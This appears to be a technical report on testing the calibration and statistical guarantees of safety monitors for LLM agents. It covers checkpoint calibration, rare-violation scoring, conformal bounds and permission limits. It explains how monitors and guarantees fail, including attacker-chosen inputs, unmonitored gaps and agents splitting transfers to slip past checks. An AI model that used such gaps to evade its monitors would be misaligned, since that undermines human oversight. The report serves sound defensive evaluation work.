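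5. Calculate a calibration error such as ECE, a proper score such as the Brier score, and a ranking measure such as AUROC.
6. Estimate the uncertainty of these measures by resampling whole runs.
7. Calculate the same measures for a baseline that knows only the step number.

If a monitor records a forecast only when the risk looks high, the tester cannot find the violations the monitor failed to predict. The tester should drop every checkpoint after the first violation in a run, because the outcome is already known by then.

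The labels need to be independent because a forecaster can learn a judge's mistakes. Huang and colleagues used the same judge model to label their predictor's training and test data. On one dataset, this judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless answers. Learning to predict those false alarms would improve the predictor's score.

### Calibration at checkpoints

Lin and colleagues adapt ECE to forecasts made during a run. Their Trajectory-Checkpoint ECE (TC-ECE) sorts the forecasts from all checkpoints of all runs into the same bins:

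$$\text{TC-ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_m - \bar p_m\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of checkpoints, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, $\bar p_m$ is their average forecast, and $\bar y_m$ is the share of them that come from runs in which the event happened. A run with six checkpoints counts six times, each time with the same outcome. A variant gives every run the same total weight.

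Because TC-ECE pools the checkpoints, errors early in a run can cancel opposite errors later on. Lin and colleagues therefore also calculate the error separately for each step number $t$ and report the average and the maximum:

$$\overline{\text{ECE}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \text{ECE}_t, \qquad \text{ECE}_{\max} = \max_t \text{ECE}_t$$

Both use absolute values, so they can't show whether the forecasts are too high or too low. The signed gap shows the direction of the error. Among the runs that reached step $t$, it is the average forecast at that step minus the share of runs in which the event happened.

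### An experiment with 954 checkpoints

Lin and colleagues tested these measures on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents. They evaluated forecasts of whether the final answer would be correct, not forecasts of violations. Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions with greedy decoding. At each of up to six steps, it could look up a page or give its final answer, and it stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. This produced 954 checkpoints. The agent answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, counting 12 runs without a final answer as failures.

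The stated probabilities had a TC-ECE of 0.125, with a 95% interval of 0.102 to 0.165. Averaged over all checkpoints, the forecast was 63.9% and the success rate was 62.6%, so the agent seems neither overconfident nor underconfident overall. The table shows each step separately, and its last column gives the signed gap after recalibration.

| Step | Runs that reached it | Average forecast | Success rate | Signed gap | Gap after recalibration |
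|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49.0% | 65.7% | −0.166 | −0.072 |
| 2 | 299 | 63.4% | 65.9% | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 256 | 84.2% | 68.0% | +0.163 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 55 | 62.4% | 34.5% | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 29 | 55.9% | 27.6% | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 15 | 45.3% | 13.3% | +0.320 | +0.414 |

The agent was underconfident over the first two steps, with a gap of −0.096, and overconfident over the last three, with a gap of +0.286. The late gap was higher than the early gap in all 5,000 resamples. A safety monitor with the same pattern would raise needless alarms early in a run and underestimate the danger later.

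Lin and colleagues recalibrated the forecasts with isotonic regression, which replaces each stated probability with the success rate observed for forecasts close to it and never reverses the order of two forecasts. They fitted it on half of the runs and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. TC-ECE fell to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect, but the late overconfidence remained.

The recalibration adjusts a 49% forecast the same way whether it comes early or late in a run. Most middling forecasts came from the first steps, where the agent succeeded more often than forecast, so the recalibration probably learned to raise them. At step 6, it raised the average forecast from 45% to 55%, although only 2 of the 15 runs succeeded. A recalibration that also used the step number could adjust early and late forecasts differently, but it would have very few late forecasts to learn from.

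### How large a gap arises by chance

The largest ECE at any single step was 0.289, or 2.3 times the pooled TC-ECE. This is weak evidence that calibration varied between steps, because small groups can produce large gaps by chance. For example, if a bin contains five runs that each have a 60% chance of success, the observed success rate will differ from a perfect forecast of 60% by 17 percentage points on average. Taking the maximum over several steps then picks out the largest of these chance gaps.

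Lin and colleagues simulated a forecaster that was calibrated at every step, using the same checkpoints and bins. In 20,000 simulations, the ratio of the largest ECE to the pooled ECE had a median of 2.2 and fell between 1.13 and 5.02 in 95% of cases. The agent's ratio of 2.3 was therefore not evidence of a problem. The ratio was unusually high only after recalibration, when it rose to 9.3.

The signed gap still showed the drift because it needs no bins and therefore gives a usable estimate even for a step with few runs. Lin and colleagues excluded steps with fewer than 30 checkpoints from the maximum, which removed steps 5 and 6, where the signed gaps were largest. They recommend reporting such steps with their sample sizes rather than omitting them.

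### What the step number already reveals

The table compares five forecasters on the same 954 checkpoints. The step-number baseline is a logistic regression whose only input is the number of steps that have passed.

| Forecaster | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Product of the confidences in each step | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
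| Step number | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Step number and final run length | 0.097 | 0.204 | 0.645 |

The raw stated confidence had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 62.6%, which would have scored 0.234. It was also less well calibrated than the step-number baseline, though it ranked runs slightly better. Neither difference from the baseline was statistically significant after correction for the experiment's 12 comparisons. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the agent's stated confidence adds anything to the step number.

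The best forecaster also depends on the measure. Of the four forecasters a monitor could use during a run, recalibrated confidence had the lowest TC-ECE, while the product of step confidences had the best Brier score and AUROC.

The intervals around these figures depend on how the tester resamples. A failed run with six checkpoints counts as one failure, not six, so the tester should resample whole runs. In this experiment, that widened the interval for stated confidence only from ±0.027 to ±0.032 because the runs were short. Refitting the recalibration and the baseline in every resample had a larger effect, raising the upper limit for the recalibrated forecasts' TC-ECE from 0.076 to 0.133.

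The last row of the table shows what happens when information from the future leaks into a forecast. The agent succeeded in 77.1% of the runs that took exactly three steps, but in only 13.3% of those that reached the six-step limit. The final length of a run therefore helps predict its outcome, but it isn't available to a monitor while the run is going on. The leak could be even larger in a safety test where the software ends each run at the first violation, because an unusually short run may reveal that a violation happened.

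The same leak can occur when a tester groups checkpoints by the fraction of the run completed. A three-step run has its first checkpoint a third of the way through, so the first quarter contains only checkpoints from runs of four or more steps. In the HotpotQA data, only 34.5% of these 55 runs succeeded, so the agent looks overconfident in the first quarter even though it was underconfident at step 1 across all runs.

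Hathidara goes further and compares successful and failed attempts only on the same task and at the same step. A forecaster then gets no credit for recognising hard tasks or noticing that a run has gone on for a long time.

### The same questions with a stronger model

In August 2026, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the same questions, prompts and step limit. Gemini answered more questions correctly (71.7%), but its TC-ECE was 0.248, about twice Qwen's. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.245 early in the run and 0.608 late, although the late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints.

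Gemini's runs were so short and similar that the baseline, the step number, had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance. Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs significantly better, whereas in ALFWorld, the household simulation, the step number had beaten stated confidence. A tester therefore can't assume that a signal that worked for one agent and task will work for another. Late overconfidence, however, appeared in all four combinations of model and task.

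These results also suggest how many labelled runs a developer needs. On the Qwen data, fitting the recalibration or the baseline to 25 runs gave a lower TC-ECE than raw stated confidence in about three quarters of resamples. Fitting them to 200 runs almost always gave a lower TC-ECE. However, more labelled runs did not improve the ranking.

### Tests in which the label is harm

Some tests of content moderation compare forecasts with whether a text is harmful, rather than whether an agent fails a task. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave about 1,400 texts from seven safety benchmarks to six general-purpose language models and four guards, which are models built to detect unsafe content. Each model decided whether to flag each text, and Hu used the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence.

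All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.126 to 0.368. OLMo 2 7B had nearly the lowest ECE (0.127) but missed 54% of the harmful texts. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest ECE and missed only 8%, but it flagged 85% of the harmless ones. A low ECE therefore doesn't mean that a model reliably detects harmful texts.

Hu also reports ECE separately for harmful and harmless texts. Llama's was 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on harmless ones, which correctly shows where its errors are. But these figures aren't calibration errors in the usual sense, because they group texts by the answer the model is trying to predict. Suppose a model flags 100 texts as harmful with 70% confidence, and 70 of them are. It is perfectly calibrated, yet the gap between confidence and outcome is 0.3 on the harmful texts and 0.7 on the harmless ones.

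The logarithmic score gives a harsher verdict. It is a proper score that averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{LS} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln \hat p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\bigr]$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. All six models did worse than this, with scores between 0.730 and 2.441. Qwen2.5-7B had the worst score despite being right on 79.5% of the texts, because the score heavily penalises confident mistakes.

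Hu then recalibrated each model with temperature scaling, which reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The scaling didn't change any decisions or the order of the forecasts, so it could not help a moderator choose which texts to send to a person. When a person reviewed the half of the texts on which the model was least confident, Gemma 2 9B's error rate on the other half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all texts. OLMo's was 24.7%, compared with 32.2%.

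*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts how often a guard is wrong with confidence above 90%. LLaDA-Guard made few such errors and had the lowest average ECE, at 0.0875. Qwen3Guard was among the best at detecting harm, but it had a higher ECE and made a larger number of such errors.

About half of the texts in Hu's test are harmful, which is much more than in ordinary use. Calibration doesn't carry over to a different rate of harm. If harmful and harmless texts otherwise look the same as in the test, a forecast $p$ that is calibrated on a balanced set should become $p'$, where

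$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

and $\pi$ is the share of harmful texts in use. When 2 texts in 1,000 are harmful, a forecast of 90% should become 1.8%. An owner who kept the original forecast would overestimate the risk by a factor of 50.

### Scoring forecasts of rare violations

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 runs contain a violation. A forecaster that gives every run a probability of zero has an ECE of only 0.002, because its forecast is 0.2 percentage points below the violation rate. The table compares this forecaster with three others. The last one identifies 100 runs as riskier than the rest, and those runs contain 10 of the 20 violations.

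| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% always | 0.0020 | 0.002000 | Infinite | 0.50 |
| 0.02% always | 0.0018 | 0.001999 | 0.0172 | 0.50 |
| 0.2% always | 0 | 0.001996 | 0.0144 | 0.50 |
| 10% for 100 runs, about 0.1% for the rest | 0 | 0.001899 | 0.0111 | 0.75 |

The Brier score is almost the same for a forecast of 0% as for one of 0.2%, because it penalises squared differences and the square of 0.002 is four millionths. Even the last forecaster, which identifies a group with a hundred times the risk of the other runs, scores only 5% better than a constant forecast of 0.2%.

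The logarithmic score depends on the ratios between predicted probabilities. It gives the zero forecast an infinite penalty, because the event happened 20 times. Compared with a constant forecast of 0.2%, a constant forecast of 0.02%, which is ten times too low, scores 19% worse, and the last forecaster scores 23% better.

That sensitivity makes the score vulnerable to labelling errors. Suppose the last forecaster had given one of the safe runs a probability of 0.001%, and a judge wrongly labelled that run as a violation. This error would add 11.5 to a total of about 111 for all 10,000 runs, making the score about 10% worse. This is another reason to have a person review every run the judge flags.

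A tester can also add up the forecasts and compare the total with the number of violations. The constant forecast of 0.02% implies 2 violations in 10,000 runs, but 20 happened, which is far too many to be chance. Even 20 violations give only a rough estimate of the average probability, because they are compatible with an expected number from 12 to 31.

The usual ten equal bins are too coarse for rare violations, because nearly every forecast falls in the lowest bin, from 0% to 10%. Boundaries at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% would keep forecasts that differ by a factor of 100 in separate bins. Each bin then needs enough runs to estimate how often violations occur in it.

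Suppose the tester wants to know whether a bin with forecasts of 10% really has a violation rate of 20%. With 100 runs in the bin, the tester could reject the forecast if 16 or more contain a violation. This happens 4% of the time if the true rate is 10% and 87% of the time if it is 20%. With 50 runs, and rejection at 10 or more violations, the chance of detecting the 20% rate falls to 56%.

For a forecast $p_0$ and a true rate $p_1$, the approximate number of runs needed is

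$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.64\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2,$$

which allows a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct forecast and gives an 80% chance of detecting a wrong one. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 70 runs. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 8,000. In the example, only 1 run in 100 gets a forecast of 10%, so filling that bin with 70 runs takes about 7,000 runs in total. Several checkpoints from the same run don't count as separate cases here, because they share an outcome.

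### When interventions hide the outcome

If a monitor stops a run, nobody learns whether a violation would have followed. Counting stopped runs as safe makes correct warnings look like false alarms. Leaving them out removes most of the high forecasts, and the runs that remain late in the task are mostly those the monitor rated safe. Lin and colleagues advise testers either to switch off the interventions or to correct for this selection.

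The simplest remedy is to let the monitor record its forecasts without acting on them. This uses only computing time in a simulated kitchen, but the owner of a real kitchen has to accept every violation that the monitor would have prevented.

A second remedy is sandboxed continuation. The monitor stops the real run, and the tester copies the run's state into a simulation where the agent continues but can't cause harm. The tester can repeat the simulation several times from the same point. Huang and colleagues did something similar with their 16 continuations of each unfinished chatbot answer, which needed no simulated tools. For an agent, the sandbox has to supply everything that would have happened next, such as how long the household agent waits at the front door. If the simulation gets this wrong, the test measures the agent's risk in the simulation rather than in the real run.

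Estimating risk from repeated continuations also leaves some sampling noise. For one model and dataset, Huang and colleagues compared risk estimates from 16 continuations with estimates from 128, and the typical difference was 0.071. The square of that difference is 0.005, so noise in the estimated risks could account for about a third of their predictor's Brier score of 0.0141. A calibration test would also need many different starting points.

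The third remedy is to let some randomly chosen runs continue. If the monitor would normally stop every run with a high forecast, the developer can have it stop a random 80% of them and let the other 20% continue. Each high-forecast run that continues then stands for five runs, itself and four that the monitor stopped.

| Forecast | Runs | Runs that continue | Violations observed | Weight | Estimated violations without intervention |
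|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 20 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| 2% | 900 | 900 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 24 | – | 48 |

Without the weights, the violation rate would appear to be 24 in 920, or 2.6%. With them, it is 4.8%. In general, if run $i$ had a probability $a_i$ of continuing, and $C_i$ is 1 if it did continue and 0 if it did not, the estimate is

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i\,Y_i}{a_i}.$$

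The estimate is right on average because the runs that continue are a random sample. If a person chose which runs to let continue, they would probably pick the ones that looked harmless, and the weights would no longer correct for the selection.

Twenty uninterrupted runs are too few to show that the 40% forecasts are too high. Six of the 20 runs (30%) contained a violation, but that result is compatible with any rate from 12% to 54%. By the formula above, telling 40% from 30% takes about 140 uninterrupted runs, or 700 high-forecast runs if one in five is allowed to continue. Those 140 runs would include at least 40 real violations.

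The developer should draw the random number once per run, not at every checkpoint. If the monitor flags a run for stopping at three checkpoints, and a separate draw at each one gives the run a 20% chance of continuing, the run has only a 0.8% chance of reaching the end. A run that does reach the end would have a weight of 125, and a few such runs would dominate the estimate.

If the intervention is a warning instead of a stop, the runs left alone also serve as the comparison group for measuring how well warnings work.

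Letting randomly chosen runs proceed without intervention is acceptable only if the owner can tolerate the resulting violations. An owner might tolerate a late warning about a pot of water, but not the deletion of a company's only copy of its customer records. For violations that serious, the tester has to rely on a sandbox and check separately how closely it matches the real system.

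## What a statistical safety guarantee promises and when it fails

A calibration test describes past forecasts. To guarantee anything about future runs, a developer also has to assume that those runs will resemble the tested ones. The phrase "safe with 95% confidence" could mean that 95% of runs contain no violation, or that the tester used a procedure whose bounds are wrong at most 5% of the time. To interpret a guarantee, a reader needs to know four things:

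- the event it covers
- what it averages over, such as runs, tasks, users or possible test results
- the confidence that the test itself was not misleading
- the assumptions that must still hold after the test

For example, if an agent runs once on each of 300 randomly chosen tasks without a violation, we can be 95% confident that its average violation rate over tasks is below 1%. This bound holds only while the agent and the mix of tasks stay the same.

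### A bound from 99 evenings

Conformal prediction uses the scores of past cases to bound the score of the next one. For the household agent, the score could be the longest time it leaves the lit stove unattended during a run.

Suppose the owner has recorded 99 evenings and accepts a 5% error rate. The bound is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores, say 8 minutes. There is then at least a 95% chance that tonight's longest absence is at most 8 minutes, so the agent has at most a 5% chance of breaking the ten-minute rule.

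To see why, add tonight's unknown score to the other 99. If tonight is no different from the recorded evenings, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the bound only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5%. In general, with $n$ recorded cases and an error rate of $\alpha$, the bound is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

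The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 evenings is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The scores can follow any distribution, and the bound is valid even if the agent is careless, though it will be longer.

For an error rate of 0.1%, the owner needs at least 999 recorded evenings. With exactly 999, the bound is the highest score on record, and with fewer, the method gives no finite bound. Showing a violation rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence took about 3,000 runs without a violation. Conformal prediction needs only a third as many because it doesn't also give a confidence level for the particular data recorded.

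The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 evenings that the owner might have recorded. If the scores are independent and have no ties, about 44% of these sets give a bound that covers less than 95% of future evenings, and about 2.5% give one that covers less than 90%.

### Average coverage and case-by-case coverage

Suppose a household has 20 equally common types of evening. On 19 of them, the agent never leaves the stove for more than 8 minutes. On the other, when a talkative neighbour comes to the door, it always does. A bound of 8 minutes has an average coverage of 95%, but it always fails when the neighbour visits, so it gives no protection to an owner whose neighbour comes every evening.

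The developer can calibrate each type separately. At a 5% error rate, this takes at least 19 evenings per type, or 380 in all, and it helps only with the types the developer thought to distinguish. Mouzouni (2026) notes in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* that nobody can guarantee coverage for every individual case without further assumptions.

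### How many answers before an unsafe one

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many answers a chatbot will give to the same prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. They call this number the time-to-unsafe-sampling. If every answer independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, there is a 90.4% chance that the first ten are all safe. The first unsafe answer is therefore at least 90% likely to be the 11th or later, so 11 is a valid 90% lower bound on the time-to-unsafe-sampling.

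For most prompts, a tester will run out of money before seeing an unsafe answer. The method deals with this in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict from the prompt alone how many answers it takes to reach a given risk of an unsafe one, such as 10%.
2. For each prompt in a separate calibration set, decide at random whether to sample as many answers as predicted or none at all.
3. Estimate how often an unsafe answer came earlier than predicted. Each sampled prompt gets a weight of one divided by its probability of being sampled.
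4. Use the least cautious predictions for which this estimate stays at or below 10%.

Sampling some prompts fully and skipping the rest makes better use of the budget. If the prediction is 100 answers and the budget averages ten per prompt, sampling 100 answers from one prompt in ten would show whether the predictions for those prompts were right, while sampling ten from every prompt rarely would.

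Let $T$ be the true number for a new prompt and $\hat L$ the lower bound. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data,

$$\Pr(T \ge \hat L) \ge 1-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration prompts and $\gamma$ is an upper limit on the weights. The experiment used about 19,900 calibration prompts and a 90% target. At 95% confidence, the square root is at least 3.2 percentage points. If the maximum number of answers per prompt is ten times the average budget, it can reach 17.6 points, and the formal guarantee falls to about 72%.

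Davidov and colleagues measured much better coverage than that. They had Llama 3.2 1B finish sentences from a collection of nearly 100,000, generated about 30 million answers, and used a classifier to label the toxic ones. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget they tried, and larger budgets gave longer, more informative bounds. Without the calibration step, the predictions were too cautious on these sentences and not cautious enough on simulated data.

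The method requires prompts drawn independently from one population, but the answers to a single prompt may depend on each other in any way. This is useful for agents that remember earlier attempts. The method could also cover an attacker who rewords a request after every refusal, as long as attackers in deployment behave like those in the calibration data.

A developer cannot safely use the bounds to pick out prompts that need no supervision. Suppose the bounds are wrong for 10 of 100 prompts, and the developer stops supervising the 20 prompts with the highest bounds. In the worst case, all 10 errors are among those 20, so half the bounds the developer relies on are wrong. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't hold for groups selected this way. They also treat the classifier's labels as correct.

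For an agent, each sample would be a complete run of the same task. Repeating the experiment with 30 million runs is infeasible, and nobody has shown how well the method works with far fewer.

### Reliability levels from repeated answers

Mouzouni's method samples ten answers to the same question from a model, groups equivalent answers and ranks the groups by size. This is called self-consistency sampling. The score for a calibration question is the rank of the highest-ranked acceptable answer, so it is 1 if the most common answer is acceptable. Conformal prediction then determines how many of the top answers to keep so that at least one is acceptable with, say, 90% probability.

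Mouzouni also calculates a reliability level, which is the number of calibration questions where the most common answer was right, divided by $n+1$. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1.

| Benchmark | Reliability level | Most common answer right in the test | Kept answers include a right one (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 96.8% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
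| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 83.4% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
| BigBench (film recommendations) | 75.4% | 76.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 69.9% | 64.6% | 70.7% |

Coverage missed the 90% target on three of the five benchmarks. Mouzouni explains that on these benchmarks, the model got more than 10% of the questions wrong in all 20 attempts, so keeping more of its answers could not have met the target. In theory, no finite number of answers is enough in this case. The software kept the top two anyway, and the guarantee did not apply.

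Mouzouni describes the reliability level as a lower bound on how often the most common answer will be right, but on MMLU and HumanEval it was higher than the share of test questions where that answer was right. Both gaps are small enough to be chance. But the reliability level is essentially the accuracy on the calibration questions, and accuracy measured on one sample overestimates the true accuracy about half the time. On HumanEval, the reliability level of 69.9% corresponds to 58 right answers out of 82, and a standard 95% confidence interval based on that count starts at about 60%.

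These experiments measured whether answers to single questions were correct, not whether agents were safe. The form of the guarantee also suits agents poorly. A person given two answers can choose the right one, but an agent carries out a single action, so knowing that one of its two most common plans is safe doesn't help if it follows the other.

### Certificates for an agent's violation rate

Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, compared three kinds of bound in tests of actual agents. They ran Claude Code on 1,200 programming problems and ChatGPT-Agent on web-browsing tasks, and labelled each run 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe). The unsafe share was 14.2% for programming and 8.9% for browsing. The programming figure includes ordinary failures as well as violations, because code that doesn't compile was also labelled unsafe.

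The paper's concentration bounds add a margin to the observed share, and this margin shrinks as the number of runs grows. The bounds assume independent runs and apply to the average rate. Hoeffding's inequality gives one margin, and the empirical Bernstein inequality gives another that depends on how much the outcomes vary. With 1,200 runs, both formulas put the upper bound for programming at 18.1%, but the paper reports 17.1% and 15.7%. Several runs per problem could explain the 17.1% figure, but no single number of runs produces both reported figures. A one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound would be about 16%.

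The conformal version has a more basic problem. Its bound is the smallest value that at least 95% of the scores are at or below. If 14.2% of the scores are 1, the bound is 1, which guarantees only that the next run's score will be at most 1. That is always true. The paper reports conformal bounds of 15.4% for programming and 10.1% for browsing, but its formula can't produce those values from these labels. Conformal prediction also bounds the next run's score, not the average rate. To be informative, it needs a graded score, such as minutes away from the stove.

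The online version uses only the 100 most recent runs and smooths the bound over time. Its guarantee is approximate and holds only if the dependence between runs fades as they get further apart. Its reported coverage was 93.7% for programming and 93.9% for browsing, slightly below the 95% target. Given the unexplained bounds, none of these figures should be used to certify safety.

### How agents break the assumptions

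Within a run, each step depends on the earlier ones. The guarantee still holds if the developer uses one score for the whole run, such as the longest absence, because then only the runs have to be exchangeable. Separate guarantees for each step are harder to combine. The simplest valid approach, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the steps. If a 50-step run is permitted a total error of 5%, each step is permitted only 0.1%, which requires at least 999 calibration cases per step.

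*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) tested this correction on a two-step system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. With a 90% target for both steps together, coverage averaged 92.7% over 12 configurations. The correction works, but it becomes less practical for long runs.

A developer can correct for a change in what users ask for if they can measure it. Suppose an errand came up on 10% of the recorded evenings but now comes up on 50%. Weighted conformal prediction gives each recorded errand evening a weight of 5 and each of the others about 0.56, so that the old data match the new mix. This works only if the agent still behaves the same way on the same kind of evening.

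An attacker can make conditions in deployment differ from those in calibration. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes models that developers calibrated when they answered alone, then deployed in groups where they read each other's answers. When the other models all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. Reweighting the questions could not repair the bound because the questions had not changed. An attacker can also find the one type of evening in twenty that the household agent's guarantee doesn't cover, and cause it every time.

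Changing the model, its tools or its settings can also invalidate a guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined eight small models on four datasets. Changing the temperature, or storing the models' weights with fewer digits, altered the scores enough that tests run with the original settings substantially overstated reliability.

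Li found a more extreme failure after moving classifiers to network traffic from a different dataset. The bound failed in 100% of cases in all 12 comparisons, even though one classifier was still right about 78% of the time. The classifiers' scores had shifted so far that in nearly every case no answer, including the right one, met the old threshold. This failure is easy to notice because the system suddenly accepts no answers, which is a sign that it needs recalibrating.

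The monitor can also distort the data used to calibrate it. Suppose it stops every run that exceeds the bound, and the developer regularly recalculates the bound from the remaining runs. The first bound covers 95% of ordinary runs. The second covers 95% of those, or about 90% of ordinary runs. The tenth covers only about 60%, so the monitor stops about four in ten ordinary runs even though the agent hasn't changed.

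### Adjusting the bound as outcomes arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which the statisticians Gibbs and Candès introduced, does not assume exchangeability. It loosens the bound after every miss, meaning an outcome beyond the bound, and tightens it slightly after every other case. If $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $\alpha_t$ is the rate used to choose the bound for case $t$, the update is

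$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.02, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.019 and any other case raises it by 0.001. One miss therefore balances 19 cases without one. Adding up the updates over $N$ cases gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{N+1}}{\eta N}.$$

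When $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the bound becomes infinite and a miss is impossible, so $\alpha_t$ can never go below −0.019. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 5%, the method therefore allows at most 53 misses in 1,000 cases, whatever the agent, its users or an attacker do.

However, the bound is sometimes useless. Three misses in a row lower $\alpha_t$ from 5% to −0.7%. If the owner has 99 recorded evenings, there is then no finite bound for about the next 17 evenings, so the owner has to supervise the agent or switch it off.

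*Green SARC* (2026), a system for controlling the costs of AI agents, illustrates the benefit of an adaptive bound. It set a cost bound using short conversations and then applied it to long ones. The fixed bound covered 98.8% of cases when the target was 90%, so it was needlessly cautious. The adaptive version brought coverage back to 90.0%. A change in the other direction would have made the fixed bound too low. The bound was on cost rather than safety, and the system could observe the cost after every case.

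| Problem | What the adaptive method still guarantees |
|---|---|
| Steps depend on earlier steps | A limit on the share of runs with a miss if each run has one score; with a score per step, only a limit on the share of steps |
| Users' requests change | The same long-run limit, but bounds may be poor until enough new outcomes arrive |
| Attackers choose the inputs | The same limit, but attackers can choose which cases are the misses |
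| The model or a tool changes | The same as for changed requests |
| The monitor stops runs | Nothing, unless some runs continue so that their outcomes are known |

The guarantee applies to the share of misses over the long run and doesn't give the probability of a miss on any particular run. It also depends on detecting the misses. If a judge overlooks half of them, the method tightens the bound when it should loosen it.

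### Limits outside the model

A developer can also prevent some violations without predicting them. An agent that lacks permission to delete a database can't delete it, even if an attacker controls everything the agent reads. This guarantee holds for every run, not just on average, and it still holds if the developer changes the model.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, describe how to build such limits into software development. The agent works on a provisional copy, where its steps may vary from run to run. The result becomes official only if it passes a fixed check, which can include automatic tests, rules about which files may change, or a person's approval. If an action's effects can't be reversed, the check has to come before the action. The paper is conceptual, so it provides no evidence of how many violations such checks prevent.

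These limits can enforce only rules that someone can write as a software check. In the simulated bank, software can easily block transfers above 1,000 dollars, but an agent could still split 2,500 dollars into three smaller payments that each pass. A daily limit would stop that, but would also stop three legitimate payments to three suppliers. A rule against sharing confidential information is even harder to write as a check. Software can block emails to outside addresses, but it can't reliably recognise a secret the agent has paraphrased.

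The check can also have gaps. Withholding permission to delete a database does little good if the agent can overwrite every row with blanks. Mandl and colleagues leave the placement of checks to the designer, who has to decide which differences between results matter. Someone still has to test whether agents find ways around the checks.

### Is a probability good enough?

Nobody can prove that a pump or a bridge will never fail. Engineers estimate failure rates, add safety margins and accept the remaining risk. Supporters of probabilistic guarantees can argue that agents should be judged the same way, and that requiring certainty would also rule out human employees.

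The usual reply is that failure rates in those fields are stable, whereas an agent's violation rate can change with a software update, a new kind of user, or a cleverly phrased request. A valve that sticks once in 1,000 uses will probably stick about as often next month.

Engineers also reach very low failure rates by combining parts that fail independently. If two valves protect the same pipe and each sticks once in a thousand uses, both will stick together about once in a million uses. Two monitors built on the same language model may miss the same violations, in which case the second adds nothing. Li proves that when failures tend to happen together, a chain in which every step must succeed is less likely to fail than if they were independent, but a system that relies on backups is more likely to fail.

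Agent developers also have no agreed failure rate to aim for, and Huo and colleagues report that each project sets its own.

Agents differ from other engineered systems partly in degree. Pumps also wear out, and engineers inspect them and retest a changed design. A developer can make an agent's violation rate more stable by freezing the model and its tools, restricting who can send it requests, and retesting after every change. If such an agent sorts one company's invoices and a clerk can undo its mistakes, a measured violation rate is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to use it. The same rate is much less useful for deciding whether to use an agent that reads emails from strangers and can delete the only copy of a database. An attacker who finds one request that causes a violation can send it repeatedly, so the owner would do better to withhold permission to delete.
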